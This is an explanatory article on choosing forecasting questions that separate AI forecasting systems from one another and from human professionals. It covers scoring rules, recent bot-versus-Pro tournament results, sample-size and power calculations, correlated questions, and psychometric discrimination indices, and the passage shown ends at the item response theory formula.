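# How to choose forecasting questions that tell AI systems apart

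## What a forecasting evaluation scores and why question choice matters

In a forecasting evaluation, organisers ask people or AI systems for the probabilities of future events, then score each probability against what happened. Meteorologists developed the method for weather forecasts in the mid-twentieth century, and psychologists later used it to find people with unusually good judgement about politics and economics. The method also appeals to AI researchers because, as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench*, a model cannot have been trained on an answer that does not exist yet.

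An evaluation's result depends on the questions as well as the forecasters. Two systems of very different skill will get similar scores if the questions all have obvious outcomes or all have unpredictable ones.

### One question from wording to score

In early 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked AI forecasting systems, or bots, 327 questions. One was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" The US government can use this designation to keep a supplier out of sensitive contracts. A title this short leaves room for dispute. For example, a court might have suspended the designation by that date. Each question therefore also has a paragraph of resolution criteria and some fine print.

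Bots had an hour and a half to answer before the question closed. Metaculus runs several dozen of its own bots, which share the same prompt but each use a different language model. Each bot searches the news and reads the question and its criteria. It then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario for each outcome, and finally a percentage. It does this five times and submits an aggregate.

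The horizon is the time between a forecast and the question's resolution. For this question it was between two weeks and four months, depending on when in the season the question opened. "Resolution" means both the moment when the organisers officially determine the outcome and the outcome itself, which here was Yes. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, so those never resolved.

The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. If one system forecasts 80% and another 60%, and the outcome is Yes, the first gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome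 that occurred. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

| Forecast for Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme probabilities. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster who says 99% and turns out wrong gets a penalty only about 50% larger than if they had said 80%. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good forecasts.

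Metaculus's head-to-head score for two forecasters is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. If the question resolves Yes, the system at 80% beats the system at 60% by 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it resolves No, the system at 80% loses by 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69 points.

Both scores are strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one from reporting the probability that they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. To see how this works for the Brier score, write p for the event probability, the chance of Yes given what anyone could have known when the forecast was made, and f for the forecast. The expected score is

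p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p. If an event has a 70% probability, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% has 0.25. Scoring the plain distance between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, would reward false certainty, because the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.42 and a forecast rounded up to 100% would have 0.30.

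The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecaster. Someone who correctly gives 50% for every fair coin toss still averages 0.25, while someone who carelessly gives 10% for events with a 2% probability averages about 0.026 and looks about ten times as good. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, whatever questions the organisers ask. But the rule does not ensure that those questions distinguish a careful forecaster from a careless one.

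### The main live evaluations

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already put a probability on the event. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, come from templates that a program fills in from statistical series. In the design Karger and colleagues described, the organisers release 1,000 questions every two weeks and score forecasts on unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. The public leaderboard now shows what Epoch AI describes as a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

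Metaculus' *FutureEval* consists of a leaderboard of models that all run on one fixed prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and human baselines. The most important baseline here is a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their track record and clear explanations. They answer a random sample of the tournament questions in private, so that bots can't copy them. Metaculus compares them with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky there.

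Prophet Arena, a project by University of Chicago researchers, takes its questions from live prediction markets. It scores the accuracy of the forecasts and the return a bettor would have earned by acting on them.

### A gap that has nearly closed

When ForecastBench started in 2024, question choice was less urgent. On 200 questions, Karger and colleagues found that expert forecasters outperformed the best language model, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two sides were equally good. FutureEval's results were similar for another year. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

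| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A team scores −20 on a yes-or-no question if it gives about 65% to the outcome that occurs and the other team gives it 80%. It scores −1.25 if it gives 79% instead.

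In Q2 2025, Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead over the bots, and every Pro finished above every bot. Less than a year later, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) gave Metaculus's spring result, a one-sided p-value of 0.247 on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which I used to calculate the last interval in the table. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring one but more uncertain, and Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

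Most of the improvement in the bots' scores between 2025 and 2026 looks real, although the mix of questions also changed. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, fell from 17 of 93 to 9 of 99. But if the bots had repeated their Q2 2025 scores on each type of question, the spring 2026 mix would have raised their average only from −20.0 to −18.7. The rankings of Metaculus's own fixed-prompt bots also suggest that the field improved. Its bot running OpenAI's o3 model came second of 96 in Q2 2025, but in spring 2026 the only Metaculus bot in the top twenty was a newer one. Ranks are a crude measure here because the number of entrants nearly doubled.

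In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments. In one-sided tests of the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

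For the human side of that comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions it last collected in 2024. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the parity finding. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. When the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), the latest ForecastBench evidence was still the July post.

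Open competitions provide some further evidence. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which was still under way and was open to both humans and bots. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, nonetheless compared such placings to exhibition results and did not consider them a stringent test (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

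### Two readings of a tie

A score near zero may mean that the two sides are equally skilled, or that the questions were too few or of the wrong kind to reveal a difference. Metaculus declines to call its spring result a tie because 99 questions cannot establish that the true difference is zero. The summer interval includes a Pro lead of six points, equivalent to forecasting 80% rather than 75% on an event that happens. Even in Q4 2024, when the Pros led by almost nine points, the interval included zero.

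More questions would narrow the interval, but a narrow interval around zero does not prove that two teams are equally skilled. If both teams answered 98% to every question in a tournament, their average score difference would be close to zero with hardly any uncertainty, even if one team were much better on harder questions. The real intervals shrank from about 17 points wide in Q2 2025 to about 7 in spring 2026, on nearly the same number of questions. Intervals shrink this way when two teams' forecasts move closer together, which can happen because the weaker team improves or because the questions leave less to disagree about. The width of an interval does not show which cause is responsible.

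In the spring tournament, the result varied with the type of question. The bot team trailed the Pros by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice, but led by 3.47 on numeric questions. These groups are small, and Metaculus advises against relying on them, but an organiser who had asked mostly numeric questions might have announced a win for the bots. The Pros scored better on 64% of all questions but finished only just ahead because many of the bots' wins were larger, so a minority of questions had a large effect on the average.

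A question contributes almost nothing to a comparison when both sides make much the same forecast, even if the outcome is dramatic. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. AI did solve one. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. Because both sides did about equally badly, the question reveals a shared blind spot but provides little evidence about which side forecasts better.

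A tie on one class of questions may not hold on another either. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one event happens, how likely is another?) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

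The leading systems and the best human forecasters are so close that adding more questions of the same kind is a slow and expensive way to find out who is ahead. Each question takes weeks or months to resolve, and professional forecasters have to be paid. So before organisers choose their questions, they need to know which ones separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

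## How much one question can reveal about skill

Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and forecaster A says 70% while forecaster B says 60%. If the event happens, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.16. If it doesn't, A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.36. So A wins by 0.07 on 70% of such questions. B, the worse forecaster, wins on the other 30%, and by a wider margin of 0.13. A's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

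### Signal and noise in a single comparison

The same calculation works for any pair of forecasts. As before, p is the event probability, which here is also A's forecast. Write b for B's forecast and X for the outcome. B's Brier score minus A's is

(b − X)² − (p − X)² = b² − p² − 2X(b − p).

Only X depends on chance. It has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the difference between the two scores has mean (b − p)² and standard deviation 2|b − p|√(p(1 − p)). The mean is the signal and the standard deviation is the noise. In the example, the signal is 0.01 and the noise is 0.092, about nine times as large. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove the same variance formula, with the market price in place of b, in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that compares AI agents with prices on the prediction market Polymarket.

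Averaging over n independent questions leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by √n. Researchers usually want a test that finds a difference between equally good forecasters only 5% of the time, in either direction, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time (its power). For this the signal has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the noise in the average. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and the number of questions is

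n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p)/(b − p)².

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the general formula for any score, which is 7.84 times the variance of the difference, divided by the square of the mean difference.

For a 70% event and a 60% forecast, n is 659. For a 95% event and an 85% forecast, n is 149, because the outcome is less random. If B's error at 70% is five percentage points instead of ten, n rises fourfold to about 2,630. FutureEval's professional forecasters answer roughly 100 questions in a season. With 100 questions and event probabilities of 70%, B's error would have to be about 26 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

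These numbers surprise many people, but a binomial calculator gives similar results. A reader of Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* proposed an example in which every event has a 45% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 45%, and a second always says 55%. The second forecaster is worse but scores better whenever more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 events and still 8% with 201.

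The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that A always knows the event probability. Suppose A is always five points off and B six, each too high or too low at random and independently of the other. On questions with a 50% event probability, B's expected loss exceeds A's by 0.06² − 0.05² = 0.0011, and the variance of the difference in loss is 0.0061. Telling them apart would take about 39,500 questions. Telling B apart from a forecaster who knew every event probability would take about 2,200.

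Another reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions cannot reveal it. Nikos Bosse, who wrote the post, replied that being consistently wrong by ten percentage points matters, and that even an error that large is hard to detect with standard tests. The reader's objection is stronger when two top teams are only one point apart.

### The best event probability depends on the errors

If B is always ten points off, questions with event probabilities near 0 or 1 separate the forecasters best, because the signal is the same at every probability and the noise falls toward the extremes. But a ten-point error is a much worse mistake at 95% than at 50%. Bosse compares two five-point moves. Going from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1.

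Log-odds put such moves on a common scale. The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and −2.94 at 5%. An error of +0.4 in log-odds turns 50% into 59.9% but 5% into only 7.3%. Detecting it takes about 805 questions at 50% and about 2,900 at 5%. For small errors of size e in log-odds, b − p is approximately e × p(1 − p), so n is approximately 31.4/(e² × p(1 − p)), and n is lowest when p is 50%. An error of −0.4 at 5% gives a forecast of 3.4% and takes about 5,900 questions to detect, about twice as many as an error of +0.4.

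A third kind of error is hedging, which shrinks every log-odds value towards zero. A hedger makes no error at 50% and larger log-odds errors as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The table gives the number of questions needed to tell a forecaster with each kind of error from one who knows the event probability. All errors are towards 50%, except in the row for 50%, where the direction makes no difference.

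| Event probability | Ten percentage points off | 0.4 off in log-odds | Log-odds shrunk by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 784 | 805 | never detectable |
| 70% | 659 | 813 | 2,106 |
| 90% | 282 | 1,586 | 478 |
| 95% | 149 | 2,865 | 376 |
| 98% | 61 | 6,745 | 356 |

The smallest question counts are the least reliable. Among 61 questions with a 98% event probability, only about one will resolve No, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the formula.

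Researchers mostly describe forecasting errors in log-odds. For human judgement, the usual model is a straight line in log-odds, with a slope for over- or underconfidence and a shift for a general tendency to say Yes or No too readily. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this model for people who judge the probability that a cell in an image is a blast cell. The equivalent for AI systems is Platt scaling, which corrects a system's log-odds by multiplying them by one constant and adding another. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses it as the last step, to undo the hedging of language models. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also tries a separate shift for each of ForecastBench's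 nine question sources.

The success of Platt scaling is evidence that AI systems make slope and shift errors, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors, which come from missed news or bad reasoning, are equally large in log-odds at every event probability. These remaining errors probably matter more for ranking systems, since a developer can correct slope and shift errors with two constants. Bosse's simulations are consistent with the table. In a second post for Metaculus, Bosse compared forecasters' actual Brier scores with the scores they would expect if their own probabilities were right. Over- and underconfidence caused the largest discrepancies on questions with event probabilities near 0 or 1, and random noise in log-odds caused the largest ones near 50%. An organiser who wants to detect both kinds of error therefore needs some questions with probabilities near 0 or 1 and some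 near 50%.

### Whether the logarithmic score changes the answer

Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score makes little difference when all the questions have the same event probability. The logarithmic score's noise is √(p(1 − p)) times the gap between the two forecasts in log-odds, and for small errors its signal is about (b − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so its ratio of signal to noise is about the same as the Brier score's. For larger errors the ratios differ somewhat. Separating 70% from 60% takes 689 questions with the logarithmic score and 659 with the Brier score, and separating 95% from 85% takes 212 and 149. The logarithmic score can take fewer questions if B is overconfident. At a 5% event probability, detecting an error of −0.4 in log-odds takes about 5,200 questions with the logarithmic score and 5,900 with the Brier score.

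The logarithmic score can need fewer questions than the Brier score on a mixed set, even when it needs more on each part separately. Suppose half the questions have a 70% event probability, half have 95%, and B is ten points too low on all of them. The Brier score then needs 404 questions and the logarithmic score needs 331. The Brier signal is 0.01 on every question, so the noisy 70% questions count as much as the less noisy 95% ones. The logarithmic signal is 0.022 at 70% and 0.051 at 95%, so the less noisy questions count more.

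The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, explains the logarithmic score's advantage. If one of two fully specified forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcomes. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their logarithmic scores. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, take this as a reason to prefer the logarithmic score in tests of equal performance. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the lemma applies only if the test's false-alarm rate is exactly the stated one. In a real tournament neither forecaster is exactly right, so that condition can fail.

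At very low probabilities, the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the event's probability. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0% is therefore expected to beat one who says 3%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty the first time such an event happens.

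Large penalties also make averages unstable. In Metaculus's first bot tournament, the in-house bot mf-bot-3 gave a 1% chance that "Rockstar" would win a music award, while the median bot gave 62%. Rockstar won, and mf-bot-3 lost 383 points on that one question. When Metaculus reviewed the results before the season ended, mf-bot-3 was 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in the head-to-head comparison with the professional forecasters, who had not answered the Rockstar question. Metaculus attributed such differences in ranking to noise.

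### Calibration, refinement and uncertainty

A standard decomposition splits a system's average Brier score into three parts. Sort the N forecasts into bins, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In bin k there are nₖ forecasts, with an average forecast of fₖ and a share oₖ of questions that resolved Yes. With ō for the base rate of the whole set,

Brier score = Σnₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²/N − Σnₖ(oₖ − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō).

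The first term is calibration, the gap between the probabilities the system gave and how often the events happened, and lower is better. The second is refinement, which measures how well the system sorted the questions into likely and unlikely ones, and higher is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every system that answers the set.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 1,499 machine-written questions about late 2025. About 29% resolved Yes, so the uncertainty term is 0.207.

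| Forecasting model | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

Refinement, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, accounts for about 70% of the difference between the best and worst models here. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scored worse because its refinement was worse.

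For a single question, or a class of questions with the same event probability p, the uncertainty term is p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that is the same for every forecaster. It is highest when p is 50%, but it doesn't measure how much a question tests, because it cancels out of the expected difference between two forecasters' scores. It only adds noise to that difference, which makes the comparison harder. The term therefore affects a question's difficulty (how badly forecasters of a given skill will score) but not its discrimination (how strongly the expected score changes with skill).

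When the events in a set have different probabilities, ō(1 − ō) measures more than chance. If half the events have a 90% probability and half have 10%, the base rate is 50% and the uncertainty term is 0.25. Only 0.09 of that comes from chance, and the other 0.16 comes from the difference between the two kinds of event. A forecaster who gives every event its true probability gets full credit for that 0.16 as refinement.

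Three cases show how badly p(1 − p) works as a guide to discrimination.

A fair die has a 50% chance of landing on an even number, so p(1 − p) is 0.25, the maximum. Every competent forecaster says 50%, so they all get the same score.

The probability that Apple's share price will be higher next month than it is now is also near 50%. Bosse and colleagues list such questions, along with the die, as failing to tell forecasters apart, because nobody should expect to beat an efficient market consistently. If the right answer is 50% and a system forecasts 52%, it takes 19,600 questions to detect the error. The question can still reveal a much larger error, such as a forecast of 80% from a system that misunderstands markets, but the leading systems no longer make many errors that large.

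An event with a 99% probability has a p(1 − p) of 0.0099. If one forecaster says 99% and the other says 97%, separating them takes 776 questions, about as many as separating forecasts of 50% and 60% when the event's probability is 50%. If the second forecaster says 90% instead, the formula gives 38. Near-certain questions usually reveal little because forecasters agree on them, not because p(1 − p) is low.

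The uncertainty term also makes a single Brier score hard to interpret. Bosse calculates that a perfect forecaster would expect a score of 0.085, which sounds excellent, on questions where the event has a probability of about 9.4% or 90.6%. On easier questions, that score would be poor. For the same reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test on 3,000 Polymarket questions, compares each model with a forecast of the base rate and with other models on the questions both models answered.

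### Paired tests

Asking both systems the same questions removes most of the luck from the comparison. In the earlier example of the 70% event, with forecasts of 70% and 60%, the variance of the difference between A's and B's scores is 0.0084 per question if they answer the same questions. If they answer different questions of the same kind, the variances of their scores add up to 0.042, and the test needs about 3,300 questions per system instead of 659.

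The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard of ordinary benchmarks and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Forecasting scores can be very noisy without pairing. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the experts' mean Brier score has a standard error of 0.019 on 157 questions and 0.031 on 41. Two independent averages with standard errors of 0.019 would have to differ by more than 0.05 for the difference to be significant, and the best and worst models in the table above differ by less than that.

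With pairing, a small set of questions can be enough if the gap is large and consistent. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, Bosse compared two forecasting platforms on 64 questions that both had asked. Metaculus had the better Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and did better on 48 of the 64 questions. A paired test found the difference in scores significant. Bosse worked for Metaculus and did not choose the questions at random, so the result is better evidence that a paired test can detect a gap with few questions than that Metaculus is more accurate.

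A paired bootstrap is an alternative to the t-test. The analyst computes the score difference on each question, resamples these differences many times, and measures how much the average varies from sample to sample. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a system whose forecasts are always one percentage point closer to the outcome than its rival's. A paired test can detect that difference, but separate confidence intervals for the two systems would probably overlap.

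### Correlated questions and the effective sample size

All the numbers so far hold only if the questions are independent. In 2024, Metaculus asked separately whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of the year. If the virus spreads widely, many of the questions resolve Yes, and if it stays contained, most resolve No. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about the outbreak will therefore do well or badly on most of the 15 questions at once.

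Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. If ρ were 0.5 for the mpox questions, the design effect would be 8 and the 15 questions would be as informative as about two independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives design effects of 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25 when the correlation is only 0.1. A comparison that needs 659 independent questions would then need about 1,250 in groups of 10 or 2,240 in groups of 25.

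The relevant correlation is between score differences, and it can differ from the correlation between outcomes. The expression for the score difference implies that if B errs in the same direction on two questions, their score differences correlate exactly as strongly as their outcomes. If B is too high on one and too low on the other, the correlation changes sign, and the luck partly cancels. Related questions are most wasteful when a single misjudgement pushes all of a system's answers in the same direction, as it easily could with mpox.

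Other AI benchmarks show how large the loss can be. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) builds its questions on industrial maintenance from a limited number of rules, about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40, and thousands of questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. This raises the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably, rising to 6 of 9 when the calculation allowed for correlation within the 14 subjects. Forecasting questions that a program writes from templates run a similar risk, and Bosse and colleagues criticise question sets built from recurring data sources for this reason.

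Metaculus gives related questions lower weights to account for correlation. Each question in a group of N logically related ones, such as "Will X be above 1?" and "Will X be above 2?", gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions get 0.5 each and count as 1.5 questions together. A repeated question gets a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on. Under the group formula, the 15 mpox questions would get 0.25 each and count as 3.75 together. The design effect gives the same total if the correlation is about 0.21. For a group of three, the two methods match at a correlation of 0.5. Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often subjective and that its weights don't capture the full pattern.

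The total weight then replaces the number of questions in the t-test. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the professional forecasters answered 122 questions, and Metaculus used a total weight of 96 to compare them with the best bot.

Weights can also change a ranking. One Metaculus bot, mf-bot-1, lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms. It ranked 13th among the bots with equal weights, but rose to sixth when those three questions together counted as 1.5 questions. Another bot, RyansAGI, fell from 18th to 36th, although it had forecast on more than 100 questions. A bot's rank is not well established if a defensible change in the weights can move it 18 places.

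Metaculus chose a weighted t-test over a weighted bootstrap after comparing the two and finding, to its surprise, that the bootstrap gave narrower intervals. For one bot with a total weight of only five, the 95% interval ran from −115 to 130 with the t-test and from −4 to 10 with the bootstrap. A bootstrap only resamples observed scores, so with a handful of questions it misses rare, very bad scores.

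### Published power analyses for AI forecasters

The most explicit calculation is in *Foresight Arena*, where Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work out how many predictions it takes to show that an agent beats the market price. They assume independent markets, event probabilities of 50%, a gap of 15 percentage points between the agent's forecast and the price, 80% power, and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

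| Agent's true Brier advantage over the market | Predictions, one-sided test | Predictions, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 7,056 |

The one-sided numbers are theirs, and replacing their multiplier with 7.84 gives the two-sided ones. They describe an advantage of 0.02 as typical of a well-calibrated agent, but it seems far from typical under their other assumptions. If the forecast and the price are always 15 points apart, an advantage of 0.02 requires the market to be wrong by about 14 points and the agent by less than one. An advantage of 0.01 still requires a market error of about 11 points. Busy prediction markets are unlikely to be that wrong on average, so the rows for smaller advantages are probably the relevant ones.

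Their own simulation supports this reading. Three of its artificial agents have information the market lacks, with average advantages between 0.003 and 0.005. After 350 predictions, none of the three was significantly better than the market. The agents are only named after real models, so the simulation's ranking is not evidence about those models.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also suggest scoring agents only where they clearly disagree with the market. This can help because, if the agent is right, the signal grows with the square of the disagreement, while the noise grows only in proportion to it. They give a different reason, that bold forecasts would shrink the standard error, but their own variance formula implies that the standard error would grow.

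Bosse's simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* makes different assumptions. It draws event probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, adds random errors to a perfect forecaster's log-odds, and applies a paired t-test to the logarithmic scores. With 100 questions and what Bosse considers a fairly large difference in skill, the test detects the difference less than half the time. A forecaster whose log-odds errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 is off by 6.5 percentage points on average, but still beats the perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The small-error approximation implies that roughly 750 questions are needed to tell these two forecasters apart.

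Results with real systems fit these calculations. Bosse and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecasts better when another model first researches three to five subquestions. On 500 questions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of bootstrap samples. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,550 questions. The AIA Forecaster's developers compared it live with market prices on 64 questions and concluded that 64 were too few to tell the two apart. Under the assumptions of *Foresight Arena*, but with a two-sided test, 64 markets would be enough to reliably detect only an advantage of 0.05 or more.

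A leaderboard needs even more questions because it compares many pairs at once. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, a 5% test would still find about nine or ten significant differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. That raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.84 to about 20, and the number of questions needed to separate 70% from 60% from 659 to about 1,700. Metaculus avoids the problem by comparing only one team of bots with one team of professionals, but it learns less about the individual bots that way.

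## Difficulty and discrimination as properties of a question

An evaluation needs fewer questions if skilled and unskilled forecasters score differently on each one. Exam designers also want questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones, and psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities, has standard ways to find them. These methods are easiest to understand on tests with right and wrong answers, which include most AI benchmarks.

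### Three classical indices

In this invented example, six AI systems answer five questions, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| System C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| System D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| System F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
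| Share correct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Upper minus lower group | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | |
| Corrected correlation | undefined | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.84 | |

The share of systems that answer correctly measures difficulty. Psychometricians call it the difficulty index, confusingly, since a higher value means an easier question.

The upper-minus-lower index measures a question's discrimination. It is the share of the best systems (here A, B and C) that answered correctly minus the share of the worst (D, E and F) that did. For Q2, the index is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

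The corrected correlation also measures discrimination. It is the correlation, across systems, between the score on one question and the total score on all the others. The three systems that got Q3 right scored 3, 3 and 2 on the other four questions, and the three that got it wrong each scored 2, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. The correction is leaving Q3 out of the total. Including it would raise the result to 0.93, because Q3 would then be partly correlated with itself.

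Q4 and Q5 are equally difficult, but only the two best systems answer Q4 correctly, while only two of the worst answer Q5 correctly. The number of pairs of systems that a question separates does not reflect this difference. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that when k of twelve systems answer correctly, the question separates k(12 − k) pairs. With six systems, Q4 and Q5 each separate 2 × 4 = 8 of the 15 pairs.

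One bad question can also distort the indices of the others. Q2 looks weak, with a correlation of 0.17, only because E and F each score a point on Q5, which puts them above D on the rest of the test. Without Q5, the correlation for Q2 rises to 0.66.

The values vary just as widely on real benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports corrected correlations for 567 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, based on 66 language models. One question reached 0.84, while others were near zero or negative.

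Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) emphasise in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that all three indices depend on which systems take the test. For example, Systems A and B gave identical answers to all five questions, so none of the questions, including Q3 with its perfect upper-minus-lower index, helps an organiser who only wants to know which of those two is better.

### The two-parameter logistic model

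Item response theory (IRT) uses a statistical model to estimate the skill of the respondents and the properties of the questions together. A common version for right-or-wrong answers is the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

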